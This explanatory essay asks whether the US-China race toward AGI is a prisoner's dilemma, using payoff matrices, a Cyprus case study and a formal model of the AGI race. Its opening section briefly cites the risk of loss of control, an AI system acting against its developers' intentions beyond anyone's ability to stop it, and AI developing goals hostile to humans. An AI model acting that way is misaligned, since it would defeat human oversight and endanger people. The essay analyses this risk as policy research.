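# Is the AI race between states a prisoner's dilemma?

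## The games used to model arms races

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and the usual American argument against slowing down is that China would not slow down as well. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) quotes Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, as saying there can be no moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China". Murphy's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026) reports that he gave much the same answer two days earlier, when an interviewer asked him about regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had already told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on work such as facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI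 race* describes his testimony as an early case of companies invoking China to ward off regulation.

Many people who talk about an AI race mean a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of that work. Restraint is worth discussing because AI development risks loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can stop it. This worry extends beyond the West. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal carried a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival.

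Analysts often call the AI race between states a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies the model to two states, and journalists have extended it to companies, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side ranks the four possible outcomes in a specific order. If a state ranks them even slightly differently, it is in a different game, with different prospects for an agreement.

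### Reading a payoff matrix

Game theory reduces a contest to players, moves and payoffs. Here the players are two states. Each can race, which means speeding up AI development at the expense of safety, or restrain, which means holding back. (The textbook terms are "defect" and "cooperate".) The two states' choices combine into four possible outcomes, and a payoff is a number for how much a state values an outcome. Simpson (2018), in *Game Theory and Peace Research*, models an ordinary arms race this way, following the classroom method of the mathematician Anatol Rapoport. High arms spending counts as racing and low spending as restraint.

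| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | −10, −10 | −100, +50 |
| A races | +50, −100 | −50, −50 |

State A chooses the row, state B chooses the column, and A's payoff is listed first in each cell. If B restrains, A gets −10 by restraining and +50 by racing. If B races, A gets −100 by restraining and −50 by racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that it is better for A whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs and races too, so both states get −50 when they could have had −10 by both restraining.

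Both states racing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing its own move alone. If one state switched to restraint while the other kept racing, its payoff would fall from −50 to −100. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either state could raise its payoff from −10 to +50 by racing. An equilibrium therefore need not be a good outcome, and a game can have more than one.

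The gap between what is stable and what is good interested Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked on military strategy. In early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row to see whether people would settle on the Nash equilibrium. The colleagues did not, but John Nash replied that behaviour over a hundred linked rounds does not tell us what is rational in a single one.

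Albert Tucker, Nash's doctoral supervisor, then wrote the prison story to explain the game to an audience of Stanford psychologists. Police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, both get a light sentence. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both confess, both get a moderate sentence. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Most accounts, including that of Abraham and colleagues, also credit Tucker with the name. But his handout, which Rasmusen (2005) dates to May 1950, was titled "A Two-Person Dilemma", and the earliest printed use of "prisoner's dilemma" that historians have found is in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

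### Four payoffs, five games

Game theorists label each of a player's four payoffs with a letter. T is the payoff for racing alone, R for both restraining, P for both racing, and S for restraining alone. In Simpson's matrix, T is +50, R is −10, P is −50 and S is −100. A game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S, and the arms race in the matrix is the standard example from international politics.

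Swapping T and R in that order gives R, T, P, S, which is an assurance game, also called the stag hunt. The second name comes from a parable of Rousseau's in which hunters surround a stag. They all eat well if everyone stays at his post, but the stag escapes if anyone leaves to chase a rabbit. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) gives disarmament as the international counterpart, where every state would most like all states to disarm but none wants to be disarmed while others are armed. The game has two equilibria, one in which both sides show restraint and one in which both race. Which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other.

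Swapping P and S instead gives the order T, R, S, P, which is the game of chicken. Two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses face, but a collision is worse for both than losing face. Neither driver has a dominant strategy. According to W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, the best move is to do the opposite of what the other driver does, so in each equilibrium one drives on and the other swerves. Nuclear brinkmanship between the United States and the Soviet Union is the usual example of chicken.

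Swapping R and P produces deadlock, with the order T, P, R, S. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, imagines that the United States and the Soviet Union both prefer an arms race to arms control. An agreement would leave each worse off, so they have no reason to make one.

Harmony is even further from the prisoner's dilemma. Restraint is the better move whatever the rival does, so cooperation needs no treaty. Oye's example is a world of convinced free traders, each of whom would open their borders even to a country that kept its own shut. Under the standard classification, there are 78 distinct games for two players with two moves each, but writers on arms races use very few. Lichbach (1990), in *When Is an Arms Rivalry a Prisoner's Dilemma?*, uses all the games above except harmony.

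### Temptation and fear

The payoff orders can be worked out from two questions about each state. Would it race if it knew that its rival would show restraint? It would if T exceeds R, and that motive is temptation. Would it race if it knew that its rival would race? It would if P exceeds S, and that motive is fear. Jervis calls these offensive and defensive incentives, and Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, measures them as T − R and P − S.

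| Temptation (T above R) | Fear (P above S) | Game | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S |
| Yes | Yes | Deadlock | T, P, R, S |
| No | Yes | Assurance | R, T, P, S |
| Yes | No | Chicken | T, R, S, P |
| No | No | Harmony | R first, P last |

The table assumes that a state always prefers its rival to restrain, whatever it does itself (R above S, and T above P). Under that assumption, fear without temptation allows only the assurance order, and temptation without fear allows only chicken. Harmony covers two orders, since S and T can rank either way between R and P. Oye's test for harmony is stricter because it requires S above T, meaning that the state would rather restrain alone than race alone.

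Where both motives are present, the ranking of R (mutual restraint) and P (mutual racing) is still open, but it doesn't affect what the states do. Take Simpson's matrix and lower the payoff for mutual restraint from −10 to −60, as might happen if both governments came to value the weapons for their own sake. Racing is still dominant for both, and an observer would see the same build-up. But both states now prefer the −50 they get from mutual racing to the −60 they would get from a treaty, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a deadlock. *Classifying games like the Prisoner's Dilemma* says that the ranking of R over P gives the dilemma "its teeth". Without that ranking, mutual racing is not a failure by the two players' own preferences. It follows, as the political scientist Harrison Wagner warns in a point Oye passes on, that someone who sees two states in conflict should first suspect deadlock,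 and only then ask why they missed a common interest.

How states behave is weak evidence of which game they are playing. According to *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, an arms race formally requires only that each side prefer mutual escalation to reducing alone (P > S), and the two sides may rank the outcomes differently.

Johnson's argument has the same limitation. "If we stop, they will not" assumes that the rival will race, so it compares only S with P. If that assumption is true and P is higher, racing is the right choice in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock or an assurance game. The rival may also have different reasons for not stopping. In a prisoner's dilemma, it races because racing suits it whatever we do. In an assurance game, it may race only because it doubts that we would stop, and it may be telling its own public exactly what Johnson tells his. Simpson's account of Rapoport's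 lectures has a related weakness. It explains the choice to confess by a rule of avoiding the worst case, but a player who follows that rule will also race in an assurance game, because the worst result of restraint (S) is lower than the worst result of racing (P). Worst-case reasoning can therefore reveal fear but not temptation, for which we need claims about the size of T, such as President Trump's "Whoever wins AI wins", quoted in Mint's *America versus China*.

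In a British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprints, W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a considerable advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off than before. Nicholson concluded that the balance favoured building. He never considered the case in which neither country built, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis. Nicholson's comparisons still partly identify the game. Britain had reason to fear being the only one not to build, since two railways were better for it than a Russian one alone. The game was not deadlock, because Britain was better off with no railways than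 with two, which would cost it money and bring no advantage. It was a prisoner's dilemma if a lone British railway was worth its cost and an assurance game if it wasn't, but Nicholson didn't say which was true.

### Order and size

The type of game depends only on the order of the payoffs. Simpson's matrix would still be a prisoner's dilemma, with the same dominant strategy, if every payoff were multiplied by a thousand. Some writers, including Clifton, also require that 2R exceed T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns at racing alone. This condition makes no difference in a single round, where each player needs to know only its own payoffs and does better by racing however much it trusts the other.

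Oye extends the point to every game played only once, writing that in theory only the order of the payoffs matters. That is too strong for assurance and chicken when a player is unsure what the rival will do. Clifton's stag hunt has R at 3, T at 2, P at 1 and S at 0. Suppose a state thinks its rival equally likely to restrain or to race. Restraint is then worth 1.5 on average (half of 3 plus half of 0), and so is racing (half of 2 plus half of 1). If lone restraint were much more dangerous, with S at −7, the order would be the same and the game would still be assurance. But restraint would be worth −2 on the same even odds, and the state should restrain only if it puts the chance of the rival's restraint above eight in nine, a threshold called its critical trust. In chicken, the aggressive move is the one that requires confidence about the rival. With Clifton's payoffs of 1 for T, 0 for R,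 −1 for S and −10 for a collision, a driver should keep going only if more than 90 percent sure that the other will swerve.

The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was largely about the size of S. According to Jervis, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. Jervis sides with neither, but concludes that a state that can withstand being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, while one that can't will move early, even if it largely trusts its rival.

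The game itself can also change if payoffs shift enough to alter their order. Bruns (2018) maps such changes for the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. In an example Oye takes from Jervis, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt as the gains from mutual restraint grow relative to the gains from exploiting the other side. Beliefs about loss of control can change the AI race in the same way. If a government comes to think that racing is likely to end in disaster, its T and P fall. If T falls below R, the government is no longer tempted to race while its rival holds back. The fear of holding back while the rival races is harder to remove, because a disaster that starts in the rival's laboratory would also harm the state that held back, so S may fall along with P.

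## Cyprus as a prisoner's dilemma

The payoffs in Simpson's arms-race matrix and in Clifton's examples are invented, which is fine for teaching. But calling a real conflict a prisoner's dilemma is a claim about what the parties want, and the obvious way to check it is to ask them. Lumsden (1973), in *The Cyprus Conflict as a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, asked student teachers from the two communities of Cyprus, and published the results sixteen months before a war split the island. Other researchers have since applied the model to a peace plan for Cyprus and to the military budgets of Greece and Turkey, with quite different results.

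### Enosis, Taksim and the division of the island

Most people in Cyprus are Greek Cypriots. Turkish Cypriots made up about a fifth of the population early in the twentieth century, when Britain ruled the island. Many Greek Cypriots wanted Enosis, or union with Greece. In 1950 their church held a vote on it, threatening to excommunicate anyone who stayed away, and almost 96 percent voted in favour. Many Turkish Cypriots feared domination by the majority and called for Taksim, the partition of the island. Lindley points out in *Historical, Tactical, and Strategic Lessons from the Partition of Cyprus* (2007) that the two aims were incompatible, so every step toward one made the community that wanted the other less secure.

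Cyprus became independent in 1960. A treaty banned Enosis (union with Greece) and Taksim (partition), and gave Britain, Greece and Turkey the right to intervene if either looked likely. The constitution reserved three of every ten ministries for Turkish Cypriots and gave each community a veto over certain matters. The government was soon deadlocked. In November 1963 the president, Archbishop Makarios, proposed 13 changes that would have reduced or abolished the Turkish Cypriots' veto and quotas. Turkey rejected them, fighting broke out five days later, and most Turkish Cypriots ended up in enclaves.

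In July 1974 the military junta in Athens inspired a coup that made a leader of the Enosis movement president. Turkey invaded within the week and by mid-August held 37 percent of the island. About a third of the Greek Cypriots fled south, and about a third of the Turkish Cypriots later moved north. United Nations (UN) troops have patrolled a buffer zone between the two sides since. The north declared itself a state in 1983, but only Turkey recognises it.

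In April 2004 the two communities voted on the Annan Plan, named after then UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, which would have reunified Cyprus as a federal state. About 65 percent of Turkish Cypriots voted yes, and about 76 percent of Greek Cypriots voted no. The last full negotiations collapsed in 2017 at Crans-Montana, Switzerland. In November 2026 the Greek Cypriot president, Nikos Christodoulides, and the Turkish Cypriot leader, Tufan Erhürman, agreed to open two new crossing points. They are due to meet the current Secretary-General, António Guterres, in New York on 10 December. According to Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides, Erhurman, Guterres to meet next week* (2026), a wider meeting with Greece, Turkey and Britain will most likely have to wait until Guterres has left office at the end of December.

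### What Lumsden measured

Lumsden asked 134 Greek Cypriot and 51 Turkish Cypriot student teachers to rate Cyprus now and in five years' time under four contingencies: peace, war, Enosis and Taksim. The students used self-anchoring scales, on which respondents, rather than the researcher, decide what the top and bottom mean. Respondents first imagine the best and worst situations they can, which become the top and bottom rungs of a ladder, and then choose the rung where another situation belongs.

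The ends of the ladder therefore differ from person to person. One student's 7 may not mean the same as another's, and nobody can add up the two communities' ratings to find which outcome is best for the island as a whole. But the type of game depends only on the order of the outcomes, and each person's ratings are enough to show that person's order.

The four contingencies fill a payoff matrix if each community can either press for its own national aim or settle for a shared state.

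| | Turkish Cypriots settle | Turkish Cypriots press |
|---|---|---|
| Greek Cypriots settle | Peace | Taksim |
| Greek Cypriots press | Enosis | War |

Peace is then R for both communities, and war is P. Enosis is T for the Greek Cypriots and S for the Turkish Cypriots, and Taksim is the reverse.

The students' ratings could have produced many other games. A player who is never indifferent can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, so two players' rankings can combine in 24 × 24 = 576 ways. Swapping the names of a player's two moves doesn't change the game, and this can be done for either player, which leaves a quarter of 576, or 144. Twelve of those games look the same from both sides. The other 132 form 66 pairs, in which one game turns into the other when the players trade places. That makes 12 + 66 = 78 games. Lumsden found that the Cyprus conflict matched one of them, the prisoner's dilemma.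 From best to worst, the Greek Cypriot order in that game is Enosis, peace, war, Taksim, and the Turkish Cypriot order is Taksim, peace, war, Enosis.

The comparisons worth measuring were whether each group preferred its own national aim to peace, which would reveal temptation, and whether it preferred war to the other group's aim, which would reveal fear. It was obvious without a survey that Greek Cypriots preferred Enosis to Taksim and that both groups preferred peace to war.

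Neither group rated war as the worst outcome. The Greek Cypriot students thought Taksim was worse, and the Turkish Cypriot students thought Enosis was. If both had ranked war last, the game would have been chicken. But each side preferred war to letting the other have what it wanted, so threatening war could not make either back down. Both also preferred peace to war, so both could gain from an agreement. Lumsden went on to discuss ways of reaching one, drawing on laboratory experiments.

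Building a single matrix from 185 people means reducing each group's ratings to one average per outcome, which can hide a split within the group. Suppose half of a group rates its own national aim at 10 and peace at 6, while the other half rates the aim at 5 and peace at 7. The aim averages 7.5 and peace 6.5, so the group as a whole looks tempted to pursue its aim, although half of its members would rather have peace. If those members also fear being the only ones to settle, they are in an assurance game and need confidence that the other side will settle too.

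The matrix also puts war and Taksim in separate cells, although in 1974 war led to Taksim. People's ratings of war depend on whether they expect their side to win. A Turkish Cypriot student who was counting on the Turkish army could well have rated war above Enosis, partly because the war would probably end in Taksim.

### The vote on the Annan Plan

In 2004 the two communities had a more definite choice, voting yes or no on a written plan. In *The Annan Plan for Cyprus as a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Koca-Atabey (2009) concluded that, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating in the referendum was always to the Turkish Cypriots' advantage. The Greek Cypriots did not want the united republic the plan would have set up.

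On this reading, the Turkish Cypriots had the preferences of harmony and the Greek Cypriots had preferences closer to deadlock, so neither fits the description of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. With these preferences, neither side makes a mistake when the Turkish Cypriots vote yes and the Greek Cypriots vote no.

Koca-Atabey also lists mutual trust among the things missing in Cyprus, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the analysis. More trust would not have changed the vote of a side that was going to vote yes anyway, or of a side that disliked the plan itself. It could have mattered if the dislike came from distrust, for instance if Greek Cypriots doubted that Turkey would keep its commitments. In that case, a settlement would have required guarantees to the Greek Cypriots, and reassuring the Turkish Cypriots would have achieved nothing.

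*Divided We Stand* (Temel 2013), an article in the *Journal of Cyprus Studies*, goes further and ranks all four possible results for each community. In the table, 1 is the best result and 4 is the worst, and the Greek Cypriots' rank comes first.

| | Turkish Cypriots vote yes | Turkish Cypriots vote no |
|---|---|---|
| Greek Cypriots vote yes | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Greek Cypriots vote no | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |

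According to Temel, the Greek Cypriots did not want the plan, so their worst result was for both sides to vote yes. Their best was to vote no while the Turkish Cypriots voted yes, because a community that agreed to join a federation would weaken its claim to be a sovereign state. The Turkish Cypriots wanted the plan, and their best result was for both sides to vote yes. Their worst was to vote yes alone, since this would weaken their claim to sovereignty without bringing a settlement.

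Temel is right that a double yes is not a Nash equilibrium, because the Greek Cypriots would gain by switching to no. But Temel then wrongly places the equilibrium at a Greek Cypriot yes and a Turkish Cypriot no. The error comes from asking which vote each community would like the other to cast, when an equilibrium depends on each community's own best vote given the other's. On Temel's ranks, the Greek Cypriots do better by voting no whatever the Turkish Cypriots do (1 beats 4, and 2 beats 3). Given that no, the Turkish Cypriots also do better by voting no (3 beats 4), so the equilibrium is a double no.

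The actual vote differed from this only in that the Turkish Cypriots voted yes. Temel thought that both communities had done the opposite of what the theory predicted, and suggests that they may not have been as rational as it assumes. A simpler explanation is that two of the Turkish Cypriots' outcomes are ranked in the wrong order. The same article describes a yes vote as a winning move for the Turkish Cypriots even if the Greek Cypriots refused, because it would earn them international sympathy and perhaps looser limits on settlement in the north. If so, they would rank a lone yes third and a double no fourth. With that swap, voting yes becomes their dominant strategy, and the equilibrium becomes a Greek Cypriot no and a Turkish Cypriot yes, which is what happened. The swap also gives the Turkish Cypriots the preferences that Koca-Atabey attributed to them.

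Much therefore depends on a ranking that nobody measured directly. Temel credits the ranks to opinion polls from before the vote, but derives them in the article from political arguments and an earlier comparison of the plan with each side's demands on seven issues. In that comparison, the plan came close to the Turkish Cypriots' demands on every issue except settlers and immigrants, but satisfied the Greek Cypriots only on territory, and only loosely. Temel then treats the 76 percent no vote as confirmation of the Greek Cypriot ranks. This confirmation is weak because Greek Cypriots with prisoner's dilemma preferences would also have voted no, as would distrustful players in an assurance game.

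Temel proposes that the European Union (EU) turn the negotiations into a stag hunt by offering growing development loans to a united Cyprus, making certain privileges depend on cooperative behaviour, and supporting films, news and broadcasts that play down the old hostility. Each community could then rely on the other's commitment to the EU, even if it didn't trust the other community. On Temel's own ranks, the Turkish Cypriots already have stag-hunt preferences (R, T, P, S), so the EU would need to change only the Greek Cypriots' preferences, moving a settlement from last place to first. But as Lindley notes, the EU lost its leverage over the Greek Cypriots when it stopped making a settlement a condition of membership, and Cyprus joined in 2004 without one.

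### Greek and Turkish military spending

Greece and Turkey are the outside powers with the most at stake in Cyprus, and both have large armies. In *The Prisoners' Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, Smith, Sola and Spagnolo (2000) treated the two countries' military budgets as a game repeated every year. They could not observe the payoffs, so they worked in the opposite direction from Lumsden. They looked at what each government did and asked what strategy would produce it.

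The data were the shares of national output that Greece and Turkey each spent on their militaries from 1958 to 1997. A statistical model sorted the years into high and low spending and estimated each country's average for both levels (roughly 6.5 and 4.4 percent of output for Greece, and 5.3 and 3.9 percent for Turkey). It also estimated the probability of moving from one level to the other in any year.

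| Years | Greece | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1960 | Low | Low |
| 1961–1967 | Low | High |
| 1968–1973 | Low | Low |
| 1974–1983 | High | High |
| 1984–1988 | High | Low |
| 1989–1997 | Low | Low |

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's last move. One well-known way is tit for tat, which here means choosing the spending level that the rival chose the year before. Smith and colleagues tested whether Greece and Turkey each copied the other in this way, and firmly rejected it for both. Turkey spent heavily for seven years from 1961 without Greece following, and Greece kept its own spending high for five years after Turkey had cut back.

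Smith and colleagues then tested whether each country switched between high and low spending independently of the other. They could not reject this hypothesis, and the model based on it did better than their others after adjusting for the number of parameters. Both countries tended to stay at the same level. When Greece's spending was high, it had a 96 percent chance of staying high the next year, and when it was low, a 95 percent chance of staying low. The figures for Turkey were 86 and 93 percent. When both countries' spending was low, there was an 88 percent chance that both would be low a year later. Smith and colleagues thought political and bureaucratic inertia was a better explanation than a race in which each government responds to the other.

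This is evidence against the prisoner's dilemma, though less direct than it looks. Racing is the dominant strategy in that game, so two governments that ignored each other could still have been playing it. But then both should have spent heavily every year, and in 18 of the 40 years both spent little. The pattern fits neither a series of separate prisoner's dilemmas with fixed payoffs nor a repeated one in which the players use tit for tat.

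The test rests on only six switches in the whole period, two by Greece and four by Turkey, which is little evidence for judging whether one country's switches depend on the other's. Both governments may also have been racing the whole time, at varying speeds, because Smith and colleagues call the spending of the 1990s low by the two countries' own historical standards but not by those of other NATO members. And even if each country chose its level independently, a shared crisis could still move both at once. This seems to have happened in 1974, the year of the invasion of Cyprus, when both switched from low to high spending.

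Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005) later found more of a connection. *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?* reports some long-run link between the two countries' military spending, but not the kind that the standard model of an arms race predicts, in which each side builds up in reaction to the other's arms.

### Is a quiet standoff a bad outcome?

In Lumsden's matrix, war results when neither community gives way. Neither has given way since 1974, but the result has been much milder than war. Lindley, writing in 2007, counted fewer than 20 deaths in and along the buffer zone in more than three decades, compared with about 600 in the fighting of the late 1950s. The UN force had shrunk from almost 6,400 soldiers to about 900. It handled some 60 to 80 incidents a month, many of them no more than an insult or a searchlight pointed at the other side. Lindley attributes the calm partly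 to the buffer zone, which keeps the two sides apart, and partly to Turkey's military superiority. Turkish forces could take the rest of the island in perhaps three days, so the Greek Cypriots have little to gain from a fight.

If refusing to settle now leads to a peaceful partition, P is far higher than it was when the students filled in their ladders. If P now exceeds R for both communities, the game has become a deadlock, and the shared gain that diplomats have sought for decades does not exist.

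Lindley argues for leaving the partition alone, at least for now, because a settlement would be risky. The Annan Plan would have brought back many features of the 1960 constitution, including group vetoes and quotas, and that constitution ended in gridlock and then in violence. If a new settlement failed in the same way, Turkey could invade again. A settlement is therefore a gamble between lasting peace and renewed war. Suppose that lasting peace is worth 10 to a community, the standoff 7 and renewed war 0. A settlement then beats the standoff only if it has a better than 70 percent chance of holding. Two people who agree about the value of peace can therefore disagree about whether this is a prisoner's dilemma, because one of them thinks a settlement is more likely to hold.

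Some evidence also suggests that many Greek Cypriots had come to prefer separation for its own sake. Lindley cites a Cyprus Broadcasting Corporation survey, covered by a newspaper in 2006, in which 48 percent of Greek Cypriots said they would rather live apart from Turkish Cypriots and 43 percent preferred living together. Among those aged 18 to 24, 63 percent were against living together, while 61 percent of those aged 65 and over, who were old enough to remember mixed villages, were for it.

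The low death toll does not prove deadlock, though, because people can be very unhappy with a peaceful arrangement. Turkish Cypriots live in a state that almost nobody recognises, and nearly two-thirds of those who voted in 2004 chose to give it up. Many Greek Cypriots never got their homes back. Lindley's article also proposes changing the existing partition. The Turkish Cypriots would give back all the land that the Annan Plan would have returned, and more, in exchange for international recognition, and the north and Turkey would eventually join the EU. Such a trade makes sense only if some arrangement exists that both communities would prefer to the standoff.

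The 2004 vote suggests that most Greek Cypriots preferred the standoff to the Annan Plan, though they may not have preferred it to every possible settlement. R is the value of a particular agreement, so the same conflict can be a deadlock over one proposed settlement and a prisoner's dilemma over another.

### Four checks

A claim that two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, whether over Cyprus or over AI, ought to survive four questions.

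**Were the preferences measured?** Asking people is the most direct method, and researchers have also tried it with decision-makers of the nuclear era. Its weakness is that respondents don't face the consequences of their answers. A student can rate Taksim as worse than war without having to fight one. Votes and budgets have consequences, so they are stronger evidence of what people want. But the same behaviour can be consistent with several different games, as the votes on the Annan Plan and the Greek and Turkish budgets show.

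The student teachers' ratings are better evidence of public feeling than of government policy. The junta in Athens and the government in Ankara decided what happened in 1974, and they may not have seen the outcomes as Cypriots did. Student teachers were still a relevant group to study, because they were training to teach and, according to Lindley, the island's separate schools had long encouraged each community to think of itself as an extension of Greece or Turkey. In the 2004 referendum, the voters themselves made the decision, so their own rankings would have been especially useful, but Temel had to infer them.

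**Are the preferences alike on both sides?** Lumsden's two groups had matching preferences, but the two sides' voters in 2004 did not, on either Koca-Atabey's reading or Temel's. Using a single name for the game obscures this difference and which side is blocking an agreement. If one side would sign today and the other prefers no deal, promises of good behaviour from the willing side will not help much, and somebody has to improve the offer.

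Lumsden's students gave their ratings before a war that drove about a third of the Greek Cypriots from their homes, and they may have ranked war differently afterwards. Official positions have also changed. The Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah reports in *UN chief secures expanded talks prospect on future of divided Cyprus* that Turkey and the Turkish Cypriot side cautiously supported a federation until the 2017 talks failed, and then took a firm stand for the north's sovereignty. Harry Tzimitras, who heads the Cyprus centre of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, was quoted in the Cypriot newspaper Politis' *Συνάντηση στη Νέα Υόρκη* in December 2026. He argues that Turkey now has less need of a Cyprus deal to improve its relations with the EU, because wars elsewhere and Europe's interest in defence cooperation have strengthened its position.

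## The argument that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A year later the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning behind such calls, then argues against it. According to this reasoning, AGI is feasible soon, and a state that controls it while its rivals do not would gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to achieve complete world domination. The reasoning also includes the claims that a country's security would depend on who holds that advantage and that some rival is already racing for it or soon will be.

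Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. Only the order of the numbers matters, and it is that of a prisoner's dilemma. The assumption that a rival is racing doesn't quite fit such a game, though. Like Johnson's argument, it gives a state reason to race out of fear that its rival will, but it doesn't show that the state would be tempted to race if its rival held back.

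A prisoner's dilemma requires slightly different premises. Being first must be worth much more than being second, and racing must raise the chance of being first. The danger that racing adds must be small enough that a state still gains by racing against a rival that holds back, but large enough that both states would rather hold back together than race together. Anyone who thinks racing is nearly harmless or nearly suicidal should therefore doubt that this is a prisoner's dilemma.

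### A model with four quantities

Abraham and colleagues turn the premises into a game that two identical states play once. Each state chooses either a "baseline" pace of development (restraint) or an "accelerated" one that gives less priority to limiting risks (racing). Neither sees the other's choice. Exactly one state will develop AGI and receive A. The other will receive B, the benefit of adopting a technology that someone else built.

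If both states make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the other is still first with probability x, which is below one half. If either state races, both lose c, which represents the added risk of misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

Abraham and colleagues leave these quantities as letters. As an illustration, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25.

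| Outcome for one state | Payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races alone (T) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 |
| Both restrain (R) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| Both race (P) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |
| Restrains alone (S) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 |

A state that races alone has a 75 percent chance of getting 10 and a 25 percent chance of getting 2, so its expected payoff is 8 minus c. If c is 1, that payoff is 7, which is more than the 6 from mutual restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, the payoff is 5, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both states, and the game is an assurance game.

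The switch comes when c equals g, the expected gain from the extra speed, leaving the danger aside. Racing against a rival that restrains raises a state's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and being first rather than second is worth A − B, so g = (0.5 − x)(A − B). In the example, racing adds 25 percentage points to the chance of gaining an extra 8, so g is 2. Racing against a rival that also races is worth the same amount, because it raises the chance of being first from x to 0.5.

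Subtracting the payoffs from one another gives the two motives for racing and the shared gain from restraint:

- Temptation (T − R) is g − c.
- Fear (P − S) is g.
- The gain from mutual restraint over mutual racing (R − P) is c.

Since A is larger than B and x is below one half, g is positive and fear is always present. Since c is positive, both states always prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Temptation, the remaining condition, is present only when g exceeds c, in which case the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c exceeds g, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. It is also an assurance game in the strict sense, because T exceeds P by g.

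The danger reduces temptation but not fear, because c lowers P and S equally. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, which presents a newer model, describes a state as partly self-deterred if it would share in the danger it creates. It adds that rivals can deter a bid simply to reach AGI first only if they can detect it. If two racers were more dangerous than one, fear would also shrink, and the game could become chicken.

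The title of Abraham and colleagues' report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, refers to only one of the model's two results. RAND's newsletter, *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), presented the work more evenly under the headline "The Race to AGI: Competition or Cooperation?" The report's preface leans toward competition. It suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until states have ways to coordinate that rest on common knowledge of the risks. The model can't support that prediction, because it contains no estimate of A, B, x or c. The report cites a 2023 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year, but that is its value to the whole world. The game depends on how much of that value a country would lose by coming second.

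### How large the danger can be

Whether c exceeds g is easier to judge if we split c into the extra probability of a disaster and the size of the loss. Suppose each state would lose 100 in a disaster, in the units of the example. Then c is 1 if racing adds one percentage point to the risk, and 3 if it adds three. The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the added risk reaches two points. Two officials who agree about everything else could therefore disagree about whether their country is in a prisoner's dilemma, because one thinks racing adds one point of risk and the other thinks it adds three.

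The threshold is so low because the disaster is much worse than coming second, which is a loss of only 8. If a government instead thinks that living under a rival's domination would be as bad as the disaster, A − B is also 100, g is 25, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma until racing adds 25 points of risk. Different views of how these two outcomes compare could explain much of the disagreement between people who favour racing and people who oppose it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary's victory, but they don't include this difference in their payoffs.

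The speed advantage from racing alone also affects g. If the state that holds back still has a 40 percent chance of being first, g in the original example falls from 2 to 0.8, and a cost of 1 is enough to remove the temptation. Racing alone can at most turn an even chance of being first into a certainty, so g can never exceed half of A − B.

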